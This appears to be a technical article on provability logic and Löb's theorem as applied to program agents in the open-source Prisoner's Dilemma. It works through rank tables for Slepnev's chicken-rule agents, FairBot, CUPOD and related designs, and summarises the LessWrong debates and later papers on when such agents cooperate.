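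Each rank also has a meaning in arithmetic. The formula □⊥, "PA is inconsistent", is true only at rank 0, so that row describes what the agents do if PA is inconsistent. The formula □□⊥, which is true at ranks 0 and 1, means that PA proves its own inconsistency, or equivalently that PA+1 is inconsistent. At rank 1, PA is therefore consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, at rank n, PA+n is inconsistent and every weaker theory in the series is consistent. If PA is sound, all of these theories are consistent and no row describes the real situation, so we read the truth from the values on which the table settles.

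The same formulas can express every solution, because every formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by ordinary connectives. This is the normal form theorem for letterless sentences, which *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) calls one of the oldest results of provability logic. Contrary's solution is ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA), and the solution for FairBot's opponent is ¬□□⊥.

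The rule for provability has to be proved in both directions. If a statement S holds at every rank, GL proves it from the equations, and so does PA, because everything GL proves is correct for provability in PA. Now suppose that S fails at rank n, and write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. Then PA proves that if □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false, then S is false. If PA also proved S, it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove □ⁿ⊥, which is false. So if PA is sound, it does not prove S.

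The rule for truth follows from this. A box □S is true in reality exactly when PA proves S, which means that S holds at every rank. In that case □S is true in every row, so its settled value is correct. If S fails at any rank, □S is false in every later row, so its settled value is again correct. The settled values of the letters and the ordinary connectives are then correct too, since the equations compute them from the boxes.

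### Two identical D-first agents

The *D-first agent* is Slepnev's agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the chicken rule in step 1 checking defection before cooperation. The agent defects if PA proves that it does not defect. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA proves that it does not cooperate. Steps 2 and 3, which find the provable payoffs and compare them, are unchanged. Suppose two D-first agents play each other.

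At rank 0 the oracle answers yes to everything, including whether the agent does not defect, so both agents defect in step 1. At rank 1, a statement counts as provable if it held at rank 0. "The agent does not defect" was false at rank 0, so the check in step 1 fails. "The agent does not cooperate" was true, so the second check makes both agents cooperate.

At rank 2, neither check does anything, because each action has occurred at a lower rank. The agents therefore reach step 2 for the first time and ask about payoffs. The answers depend on what happened at ranks 0 and 1.

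| Statement | Rank 0: both defect | Rank 1: both cooperate | Provable at rank 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 | true | true | yes |
| If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 (or 1, or 5) | true | false | no |
| If the agent defects, it gets 1 | true | true | yes |
| If the agent defects, it gets 5 (or 0, or 3) | false | true | no |

A conditional about an action is automatically true in any row where the agent does not take that action. The provable payoff for cooperating therefore depends only on rank 1, and the provable payoff for defecting depends only on rank 0. Each agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. Rank 2 adds another row of mutual cooperation, which changes none of the answers, so all later rows are the same.

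| Rank | First agent | Second agent | What decides the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | chicken rule, first check |
| 1 | C | C | chicken rule, second check |
| 2 | C | C | comparison of 3 with 1 |
| 3 and above | C | C | comparison of 3 with 1 |

The agents cooperate. PA+1 proves this, but PA does not, because the agents defect at rank 0. If they did not defect at any rank, every payoff for defecting would be provable, including 5. The chicken rule prevents this by making each action occur at rank 0 or rank 1. This part of the table would be the same against any opponent, because the chicken rule depends only on the agent's own action.

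We can reach the same result with a single equation. The two agents have the same equations with the players exchanged, so by uniqueness PA proves that they act alike, even if their texts differ. PA therefore proves that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, and can prove that step 2 will find these payoffs, so the agent never gives up. It defects if PA proves that it cooperates, and cooperates otherwise, which is Contrary's equation c ↔ ¬□c. Each agent's cooperation is thus provably equivalent to Con(PA).

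Two identical *C-first agents*, which check cooperation first, cooperate at rank 0, defect at rank 1, and cooperate from rank 2 on. They get the same payoffs as the D-first pair, but proving that they cooperate takes PA+2 instead of PA+1. The table for Newcomb's problem has the same form, with one-boxing in place of cooperation. A reply to Slepnev suggested using "something like ZFC" to prove that his agent one-boxes, but the ranks show that PA+2 is enough, whichever action the agent checks first.

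### Agents the method cannot handle

The method applies to any pair of agents whose behavior can be written as fully modalized formulas. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent* as one whose action against any opponent is given by a fully modalized formula. The formula can refer to what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Each match with a simpler agent gets its own columns in the table. The formula can also refer to the agent's own action, because the fixed-point theorem can eliminate such references.

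CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike. CliqueBot does not, because it cooperates with its own text and defects against an equivalent program written differently. For a single opponent, we can compare the texts ourselves and enter the result in the table as a constant, but no modal formula gives CliqueBot's action against every opponent.

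GL also cannot describe agents that ask about all programs. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates only if some theory proves that the opponent is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Unexploitability is a claim about every possible program, so stating it requires a quantifier, which GL does not have. They left open whether there is a tractable way to study such agents. Arbital describes the loss of quantifiers as a tradeoff for having a logic in which a computer can decide every question.

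A program's action may also depend on an arithmetical statement that none of the theories PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... decides. For example, a program could cooperate exactly when PA+ω, the theory that contains the axioms of every PA+n, is consistent. Then no PA+n proves that the program cooperates. This cannot happen in a match between modal agents. If their table has k boxes, it settles by rank k, so PA+k proves what each agent does.

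Sometimes the equations contain a letter q that stands for an outside statement, such as an unsolved conjecture. The fixed-point theorem still gives a solution, but the solution contains q. In an example from Arbital, the equation p ↔ ¬□(q → p) has the solution ¬□¬q, so a program with this equation cooperates exactly when PA does not refute q. This shows what the program's choice depends on, but we cannot use the table of ranks to find out whether PA refutes q.

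### What the calculation costs

A program can decide whether any formula is a theorem of GL, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. Many complexity theorists believe that it cannot be solved in polynomial time. *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Pakhomov, 2013) notes that GL is already this hard for formulas with a single letter, while formulas without letters can be decided in polynomial time.

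The difference arises because, without letters from outside, the same formulas are true at all worlds of the same rank, so we only have to check one chain. Some modal logics lack this shortcut. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) points out that in K, the basic modal logic on which GL builds, formulas without letters are as hard to decide as formulas with letters.

A match between two fully specified agents is one of the easy cases if we avoid needlessly long formulas. At each rank, we can run each agent's code with the answers taken from the earlier rows, instead of writing out a formula that lists every pattern of answers. For the D-first agent, which asks ten questions, that list would have 1,024 patterns. Two agents with ten questions each need at most 21 rows, and the identical D-first pair settles at rank 2.

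Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what two modal agents do against each other, and used it to check the results of the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, which they wrote with others. *A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was efficient enough for this, and suggests that PSPACE-completeness may not matter much in practice because the formulas of interest are mostly short.

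## Why proofs about the other agent fail

Two identical D-first agents cooperate, and so do two identical C-first agents. But when a D-first agent plays a C-first agent, both give up. Their programs differ only in the order of the two checks in step 1, and if PA is sound, neither check ever produces an action. The order still matters because it determines what the agents do in a model of PA in which PA is inconsistent. PA cannot prove any statement about them that is false in such a model.

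### What an inconsistent model rules out

Rank 0 of the table shows what the agents do in an inconsistent model, where every question gets a "yes". PA proves a statement about the agents only if the statement is true at every rank. So PA does not prove a statement that is false at rank 0, and it may still fail to prove one that is true there, because the statement could be false at a later rank.

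An agent's reaction to a "yes" determines what it does at rank 0. FairBot, the agent from Barasz and colleagues that cooperates when its opponent provably does, cooperates at rank 0. A D-first agent defects there, so PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates with anyone, including its twin.

Slepnev's agent does not need to prove what its opponent does. It only needs to prove conditionals such as "if the agent defects, it gets 1", and a conditional like this is automatically true in any model where the agent does something else. An inconsistent model therefore restricts the provable payoff only for the action the agent takes in that model. For example, if a D-first agent's opponent cooperates at rank 0, the agent gets 5 for defecting there, so PA cannot prove that defecting pays 1, 3 or 0, even if the opponent in fact defects.

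### A D-first agent against a C-first agent

In March 2013 Karl, a contributor to LessWrong, where Slepnev had published his agent, pointed out that the agent's definition was incomplete because it did not give the order of the checks in step 1. Karl had at first thought the order obviously made no difference. A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had made the same claim about Newcomb's problem, arguing that step 1 produces an action only if the theory is unsound.

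Karl's counterexample was the match between a D-first and a C-first agent. The payoff table does not cover a player whose opponent gives up, so we will pay that player as if the opponent had defected. With the smaller steps filled in, Karl's argument is as follows:

1. In an inconsistent model, the D-first agent defects and the C-first agent cooperates, so they get 5 and 0.
2. The only payoff PA could prove for the D-first agent's defection is therefore 5. The only payoff it could prove for the C-first agent's cooperation is 0.
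3. Suppose the D-first agent does not give up. Then it has found a payoff for defecting, which must be 5. Cooperating never pays more than 3, so the agent defects.
4. PA is sound, so the agent really gets 5. This means that the C-first agent cooperates.
5. But the C-first agent expects 0 from cooperating. It would cooperate only if it had found no higher payoff for defecting, and defecting always pays at least 1. So it does not cooperate.
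6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the D-first agent gives up.

Lines 3 and 5 assume that the agents do not find impossible payoffs, such as 5 for cooperating. The chicken rule ensures this, as it did in Newcomb's problem.

The argument leaves open what the C-first agent finally does, but we can find out by calculating the ranks.

| Rank | D-first agent | C-first agent | Payoffs | What decides the actions |
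|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | 5, 0 | chicken rule, first check |
| 1 | C | D | 0, 5 | chicken rule, second check |
| 2 | D | D | 1, 1 | comparison of 5 for D with 0 for C |
| 3 and above | gives up | gives up | none | no provable payoff for D |

Below rank 2, each agent has defected once and got 5, and cooperated once and got 0. At rank 2, each therefore expects 5 from defecting, so both defect. Each then gets only 1, so "if the agent defects, it gets 5" is false at rank 2 and no longer provable at rank 3. "If the agent defects, it gets 1" is not provable either, because it was false for the D-first agent at rank 0 and for the C-first agent at rank 1. Each agent can still prove that it gets 0 if it cooperates, but Slepnev's agent needs a payoff for every action, so both give up.

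Karl also stated the obstacle for any universe. Suppose an agent gets the payoff u₀ in some inconsistent model. In that model, the agent takes the first action it checks, so u₀ is the only payoff that PA could prove for that action. If the agent gets different payoffs in two inconsistent models, PA cannot prove any payoff for that action, and the agent gives up. This can happen when the payoff depends on an arithmetical statement that PA does not decide.

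In the match above, this generalisation explains why the D-first agent fails but not why the C-first agent does. The C-first agent has a provable payoff for cooperation, which it checks first, but not for defection, its second action, which it first takes at rank 1. Models in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not restrict the second action in the same way as inconsistent models restrict the first.

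### Which opponents get cooperation

By the same reasoning, a D-first agent cooperates exactly when the opponent defects at rank 0 and cooperates at every later rank. The only payoff the agent can prove for defecting is the one it gets at rank 0, which is 5 if the opponent cooperates there and 1 if it defects. The only payoff it can prove for cooperating is the one it gets at rank 1, which is 3 if the opponent cooperates there and 0 if it defects. Cooperating has the higher payoff only when the agent compares 3 with 1, so the opponent has to defect at rank 0 and cooperate at rank 1. The agent then cooperates from rank 2 on, and "if the agent cooperates, it gets 3" stays provable only if the opponent also cooperates at all those ranks.

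A D-first agent therefore cooperates with an opponent exactly when the opponent defects at rank 0 and cooperates at every later rank, which means PA must prove that the opponent's cooperation is equivalent to Con(PA). A C-first agent needs an opponent that cooperates at rank 0, defects at rank 1 and cooperates from rank 2 on. In both cases the opponent must make the same moves as the agent, including at the two ranks where the chicken rule decides.

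We can test this on three programs that ignore their opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and Contrary, which cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that Contrary cooperates.

| Opponent | Its moves at ranks 0, 1, 2, ... | D-first agent's provable payoffs | D-first agent | C-first agent's provable payoffs | C-first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C, C, C, ... | 3 for C, 5 for D | D | 3 for C, 5 for D | D |
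| Always defects | D, D, D, ... | 0 for C, 1 for D | D | 0 for C, 1 for D | D |
| Contrary | D, C, C, ... | 3 for C, 1 for D | C | 0 for C, 5 for D | D |

Contrary cooperates whatever the other player does, so an agent that knows this could defect and get 5, as the C-first agent does. The D-first agent cooperates and gets 3, because PA proves that it would get only 1 by defecting. The D-first agent defects only at rank 0, where Contrary also defects. PA proves that the two programs act alike, so the D-first agent treats Contrary as it would treat a twin, although nothing in Contrary's code refers to the D-first agent.

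An agent can make this kind of mistake without any opponent. Suppose it can take 5 or 10. It gets 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10, except that it gets 0 for taking 10 if PA proves that it does not take 10. If PA is sound, an agent that takes 10 always gets 10, because PA cannot prove that it doesn't. But Slepnev's agent ends up taking 5. If it checks 10 first, it takes 10 at rank 0, where everything is provable, and gets 0. If it checks 5 first, it takes 10 at rank 1, where "the agent does not take 10" is provable because it was true at rank 0, and also gets 0. In both cases, from rank 2 on, it compares 0 for taking 10 with 5 for taking 5.

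The chicken rule works as intended here. PA does not prove that the agent refuses the 10, and it proves exactly one payoff for each action. But the payoff for taking the 10 comes only from models in which the agent takes it because PA "proves" that it does not. The rule guarantees that for each action there is a model in which the agent takes it, but the payoff in such a model may differ from what the universe would really pay.

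### What the two checks imply about PA

Slepnev had already studied what follows if an agent acts in step 1. While discussing non-identical opponents in the comments under his 2011 post, he found the lemma that if PA proves that an agent does not take the first action it checks, then PA is inconsistent. The proof is the same as for the agent written as a formula of arithmetic. PA can also carry out this proof, so PA proves □¬P → □⊥, where P is "the agent takes the first action it checks".

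Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, every agent with the chicken rule gets a "yes" to its first check and acts on it. PA can therefore prove that if one such agent acts on its first check, they all do.

Slepnev thought the proof extended to the second action, but another reader found that it gave a weaker result, again the same as for the agent written as a formula. If Q is "the agent takes the second action it checks", PA proves only □¬Q → □□⊥. A proof that the agent does not take this action would imply that PA+1 is inconsistent, but not that PA is. We cannot strengthen this result because the agent acts on its second check at rank 1, where PA is consistent and PA+1 is not.

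Slepnev agreed that his proof had a hole, and at first doubted that the agents still had to apply the rule together. The reader showed that they did. Suppose that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Then PA proves that the first check succeeds, and so that the agent takes its first action and not its second. Because PA is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent does not take its first action, so the first check fails. The second check succeeds, and the agent takes its second action. This holds for every agent with the rule, whoever its opponent is.

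The reader's version assumed that the agent has only two actions, and left open what happens with more. We can use the ranks to answer this too. At each rank from 0 to 2, an agent that checks three actions takes the first action on its list that it has not taken at a lower rank. It therefore takes the first action at rank 0, the second at rank 1 and the third at rank 2, so a proof that it does not take the third action would imply only that PA+2 is inconsistent.

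*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) uses the two lemmas to prove that two copies of an agent act alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the labels C and D exchanged. The proof has three cases. If PA is inconsistent, both copies take D. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both take C. If PA+1 is consistent, neither copy acts on the chicken rule, and a separate argument shows that their ordinary choices match. PA can prove that the copies act alike without proving which case holds.

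The first two cases work only because both copies check D first. The lemmas guarantee that two agents act on the chicken rule at the same check, but not that they take the same action. Karl's agents both act on their first check at rank 0 and on their second check at rank 1, but they take opposite actions each time.

### An opponent that looks for matching moves

Slepnev's withdrawn eight-step argument was a reply to Douglas, who had proposed the opponent that cooperates exactly when both players make the same move. As Douglas later noted, we cannot take this rule literally. If the other player always defects, the opponent should cooperate if it defects and defect if it cooperates. With Slepnev's reading, in which the opponent cooperates only if PA proves that both act alike, the argument ran:

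1. PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in PA.
2. So PA cannot prove that "the agent does not cooperate" is unprovable.
3. So PA cannot prove that the agent will not act in step 1.
4. So PA cannot prove that the agent and its opponent act alike.
5. So the opponent defects, and PA cannot prove that it does.
6. So the agent cannot find proofs that the opponent defects whatever the agent does.
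7. The agent also cannot find a complete set of payoffs in which one of its actions leads the opponent to cooperate. If it did, it would take that action and the opponent would cooperate, but the opponent defects.
8. So the agent cannot find a complete set of payoffs at all, and gives up.

Douglas objected that the inference from line 3 to line 4 would apply to any opponent, including the agent itself, even though PA can prove that the agent acts like itself. Two agents may both act in step 1 and still make the same move. Douglas also saw a smaller gap between lines 5 and 6. If PA proved that the opponent defects both when the agent cooperates and when the agent defects, this would not prove that the opponent defects, because the agent might give up instead. He doubted that this second gap would help the agent.

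Slepnev's version of the opponent has no chicken rule, but Douglas explained that he had meant the opponent to have one too. The table shows a D-first agent's match against each version. In the second match, the opponent checks defection first and looks for matching moves only if neither check succeeds.

| Rank | D-first agent | Opponent without a chicken rule | D-first agent | D-first opponent with a chicken rule |
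|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | D | D |
| 1 | C | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 and above | gives up | D | C | C |

Without a chicken rule, the opponent cooperates at rank 0 because it gets a "yes" when it asks whether both act alike. The agent defects at rank 0, so from rank 1 on the answer is "no" and the opponent defects. The agent gets 5 for defecting at rank 0 but only 1 at rank 2, so it cannot prove any payoff for defecting and gives up.

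Slepnev's conclusion was therefore right for the opponent he had in mind, even though his argument was invalid. Line 4 is true in this match because the players act differently at rank 0, but it does not follow from line 3. A C-first agent also gives up against this opponent. Both players cooperate at rank 0, but at rank 1 the agent defects while the opponent still cooperates, and the agent then expects 5 from defecting.

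If the opponent's chicken rule also checks defection first, the opponent makes the same moves as the agent at ranks 0 and 1. At rank 2, PA proves that they act alike, so the opponent cooperates. The agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates too. Line 3 is still true, but line 4 is false. If the opponent checks cooperation first instead, the players make opposite moves at ranks 0 and 1. The agent gives up again, and the opponent defects.

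Douglas also proposed three versions of the opponent, which differ in how they act when they cannot prove that the moves match. Let M be the statement that if one player cooperates, so does the other, and if that player defects, so does the other. All three versions cooperate if PA proves M. The first defects otherwise. The second defects if PA refutes M and gives up if PA neither proves nor refutes it. The third considers the two parts of M separately. It gives up if PA leaves either part undecided, and defects if PA decides both and refutes at least one.

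Douglas thought the third opponent was similar enough to Slepnev's agent that the two would cooperate by symmetry, and that this made cooperation with the first opponent more likely. Slepnev replied that the conclusions might be right but the proofs were vague. All three opponents do cooperate if each has a chicken rule in the same order as the agent's. M is true at ranks 0 and 1, so from rank 2 on they never reach the instructions in which they differ.

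### A stronger oracle without the chicken rule

One commenter under Karl's post suggested dropping the chicken rule and searching for lower bounds on payoffs instead, as in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*. The agent in that post has an arbitrary time limit, which the commenter proposed to avoid by using an oracle for general Turing machines. These machines can keep revising their output and never indicate that it is final. The oracle reports the output such a machine settles on, if any. A machine could list all theorems of the form "if the agent takes a, it gets at least u" and keep the action with the highest bound found so far. The commenter liked this design because it needs no chicken rule and works with infinitely many actions.

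Karl replied that the Löbian argument against a search without a time limit applies here too, so the agent gives up. The commenter accepted this and saw no way to fix the design without adding an equivalent of the chicken rule.

A ceiling on the bounds stops this argument, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has a natural one because no payoff exceeds 5. Suppose each agent finds the highest provable bound for each action among 0, 1, 3 and 5, and takes the action with the higher bound. At rank 0 every bound is provable, so both actions get 5 and the agent has to break the tie. Two agents that break ties in the same way cooperate from rank 2 on. If one chooses defection in a tie and the other cooperation, they do this:

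| Rank | Agent that defects in a tie | Agent that cooperates in a tie | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 1 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 3 and above | D | D | 1, 1 |

These agents never give up, because a lower bound stays true when the agent gets more at another rank. But by rank 3 each can prove only that it gets at least 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by defecting, so both defect. The tie-breaking rule causes the same problem as the order of the checks did, because it decides what the agents do at rank 0. Benson-Tilsen proved that it is safe to ask about the highest payoff first, but his proof does not apply here because he assumed that the payoff depends only on the agent's own action.

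### Searching the theorems in one list

The same commenter then asked why the agent should check its actions one at a time. It could instead go through all the theorems of PA in some order and take action a as soon as it finds a theorem that it does not take a. The commenter had originally understood Slepnev's chicken rule this way. Would two agents that go through the theorems in different orders still have Karl's problem?

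Karl replied that it depends on how much the orders differ. In an inconsistent model, each agent finds both "the agent does not cooperate" and "the agent does not defect" among the theorems, and acts on whichever comes first. Two agents avoid the problem if PA proves that whenever both find such a theorem, their first ones rule out the same action. Otherwise there is a model of PA in which the agents make different moves, and they are in the same situation as the D-first and C-first agents.

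This condition is hard to check. If PA is sound, none of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... codes a proof of either theorem, so in an inconsistent model the first proof on the list has a non-standard code number. We therefore cannot run the search to find out which theorem comes first. Provability logic does not help either, because it can express that a statement has a proof but not that one statement has an earlier proof than another.

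Giving both agents the same list may not be enough. If their programs differ only in the name of a variable, "the first agent does not defect" and "the second agent does not defect" are still different sentences, and their proofs may appear at different places on the list. Renaming a variable has no effect when the checks are separate. The proposal removes the explicit order of the checks but may make agents sensitive to details of their code that the original rule ignores.

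Karl replied more generally that any such agent depends on what happens in a model where everything is provable. Changing the procedure can change what the agent does in that model, but PA still cannot prove anything that is false there.

### Acting without the missing proof

Commenters on Karl's post also discussed whether an agent should cooperate with a version of itself that has "an innocent-looking modification", even though it cannot prove that this version will not exploit it.

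An agent can take a default action instead of giving up. In Nisan's version of the agent, the default is to defect. The D-first and C-first agents then make the same moves as before at ranks 0 to 2, and defect from rank 3 on. They get 1 each.

With cooperation as the default, the same two agents cooperate from rank 3 on. Defecting still has no provable payoff, so neither returns to it, and they get 3 each. An agent with this default still defects against a program that always defects, because both payoffs are provable, 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it never uses the default.

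But cooperating by default is unsafe against the matching opponent without a chicken rule. A D-first agent with this default makes the same moves as before at ranks 0 to 2. At rank 3 it can prove that cooperating yields 0, but it cannot prove any payoff for defecting to compare this with, so it cooperates. The opponent continues to defect because PA does not prove that the two act alike, so the agent gets 0 and the opponent gets 5.

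An agent could also ignore any action without a provable payoff and choose among the rest. When a D-first agent plays a C-first agent, this only postpones the failure. At rank 3 each can still prove that it gets 0 if it cooperates, so both cooperate, and each gets 3. The statement "if the agent cooperates, it gets 0" is then false, so from rank 4 on neither action has a provable payoff.

In reply to the question about modified opponents, a commenter wrote that to get different agents to cooperate, we first have to say how different they may be. One could construct families of agents whose members all cooperate with each other. But the commenter thought UDT was essentially a single-player theory, because an agent looks for perfect logical correlates of itself in the world. The commenter thought multiplayer games probably needed a big new insight.

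## Choosing agents whose cooperation can be proved

Two D-first agents cooperate, but PA cannot prove it, because they defect in an inconsistent model, where the oracle answers yes to every question. The simplest fix is to choose agents that cooperate when the oracle answers yes. Their behavior at rank 0 then doesn't prevent a proof that they cooperate.

FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, is such an agent. Barasz and colleagues define their modal agents in levels. The formula of a level-0 agent has a single letter, q, which stands for "the opponent cooperates with this agent". FairBot has level 0, and its formula is □q. At higher levels, the formula can also refer to what the opponent does against agents of lower levels.

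### Two FairBots

Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A from the FairBots' code.

1. PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from the two definitions.
2. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both cooperate also yields a proof for each.
3. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
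4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The oracle therefore answers yes to both FairBots, and both cooperate. The table of ranks gives the same result.

| Rank | □B | □A | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |
| 2 and above | true | true | C | C |

Since both cooperate at every rank, PA itself proves it. For two D-first agents, PA proves only that their cooperation is equivalent to Con(PA).

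Mutual defection is not a solution for two FairBots, although at first it looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. If both defected, PA would not prove that either cooperates, so both would be following their rule. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the "positive criterion for action", meaning that a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. For mutual defection to solve the equations, PA would have to prove that the oracle answers no, which it can never do.

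A FairBot with a limited proof search cooperates with itself, but many people expect it to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe presentations in which they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what this program does against itself. After a few minutes' discussion, about 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Their usual reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof that such a proof exists, and so on without end, a regress that Löb's theorem avoids.

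### Why FairBot must cooperate at rank 0

A more cautious designer might want an agent that gets FairBot's results without cooperating in an inconsistent model. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* implies that this is impossible for agents of level 0 whose formulas have no box inside another box. Such an agent can check whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates and whether PA proves that it defects. If PA proves both, it is inconsistent, so the agent gains nothing from a separate check for inconsistency. We can list what the agent may do if it must never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

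| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | PA proves that the opponent defects | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | cooperate or defect |
| yes | no | cooperate or defect |
| no | yes | defect |
| no | no | defect |

To cooperate with a copy of itself, the agent must cooperate when PA proves only that the opponent cooperates. If PA is consistent, it never proves both that the opponent cooperates and that the opponent defects, so defecting in that case might seem harmless. An agent that did so would be a FairBot with a consistency check, which cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

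Two of these agents defect at rank 0, so "the opponent cooperates" is not provable at any later rank, and they defect at every rank. The extra condition is true, but it prevents cooperation. FairBot is the only agent of this kind that no opponent can exploit and that cooperates with a copy of itself.

There are others if a formula can have a box inside a box. The same comment gives the agent with the formula □□q, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its copy by Löb's theorem, and applying the soundness of PA twice shows that no opponent can exploit it. But it cooperates with an unconditional defector at ranks 0 and 1, while FairBot does so only at rank 0.

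### Protection from exploitation

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does, and then the opponent really cooperates.

Searching for proofs in a consistent theory is not enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. Suppose a version of FairBot searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction", which is a consistent but unsound theory. Its opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and otherwise defects. The theory proves that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent defects and gets 5.

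PA cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable, because FairBot cooperates with an unconditional defector at rank 0. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against this opponent.

No program can exploit FairBot, so none gets more than 3 against it. If two designers both submit FairBot, neither can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which designers choose programs. Two copies of CliqueBot are also an equilibrium, but their designers have to agree on the exact text in advance. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) emphasises that its agents need no such coordination.

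### FairBots that look different

Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, since the proof above uses only their equations. They can even use different theories. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA with the axiom "PA proves a contradiction". These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA. PA can therefore prove that if PA proves "both cooperate", each FairBot finds the proof it needs and both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they cooperate, and so do both of the stronger theories.

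A FairBot can also be hard to recognise from its rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that a rule published by Slepnev, "cooperate if PA proves that both players act alike", is equivalent to FairBot's. If f is "this agent cooperates" and g is "the opponent cooperates", Slepnev's rule is f ↔ □(f ↔ g). To check that □g is a solution for f, we show that PA proves g exactly when it proves □g ↔ g. If PA proves g, it also proves □g, so it proves □g ↔ g. Conversely, if PA proves □g ↔ g, then it proves □g → g, so it proves g by Löb's theorem. This argument can be formalised in GL, and the solution is unique by the fixed-point theorem.

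The opponent in Slepnev's withdrawn eight-step argument was a FairBot. It defected against both the D-first and the C-first agents, and both agents gave up. FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate at every rank, but Slepnev's chicken rule makes an agent defect at rank 0 or rank 1. The repair therefore works only if both designers adopt it.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether cooperative programs built on different principles cooperate with each other. One of these programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if PA proves "if this program cooperates, so does the opponent". Another, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Two ε-grounded Fair Bots do not simulate each other forever, because eventually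 one cooperates without running the other.

Oesterheld showed that FairBot, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperate in any combination. When FairBot plays the ε-grounded program, PA proves that if FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, whether or not it copies FairBot. PA also proves that FairBot cooperates if the ε-grounded program provably does. Together, these statements imply that the ε-grounded program cooperates if it provably cooperates, which is the premise of Löb's theorem.

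These pairs are also Nash equilibria if ε is small enough. An unconditional defector gets 5 from the ε-grounded program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4ε. This is no better than the 3 from cooperation if ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld's limit is 2/3, because in his payoff table defecting against a cooperator pays only 4.)

### Cooperating unless defection is provable

FairBot defects unless it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues compare it with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), which defects if PA proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. If PA is sound, CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that also defect. Many readers therefore expect CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot.

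But two CUPODs defect. At rank 0 the oracle confirms that the opponent defects, so both defect, and "the opponent defects" stays provable at every later rank. The four-line PA proof for two FairBots also works here, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Critch and colleagues proved that two CUPODs defect and two FairBots cooperate when each agent searches all proofs up to a given length, if that length is large enough.

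When FairBot plays CUPOD, let f be "FairBot cooperates" and g "CUPOD cooperates". The equations are f ↔ □g and g ↔ ¬□¬f.

| Rank | □g | □¬f | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 and above | false | false | D | C |

FairBot gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0. We can also derive this without the table. If d is "FairBot defects" and g is "CUPOD cooperates", the equations become d ↔ ¬□g and g ↔ ¬□d. Exchanging d and g leaves the equations unchanged, so PA proves that d and g are equivalent, and each satisfies Contrary's equation g ↔ ¬□g. FairBot's defection and CUPOD's cooperation are therefore both equivalent to Con(PA). CUPOD cooperates, but FairBot cannot prove that it does, so FairBot defects.

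Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for the finite versions but could not prove it, because one program's search may run out without the other program being able to prove that it has. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since resolved the problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean.

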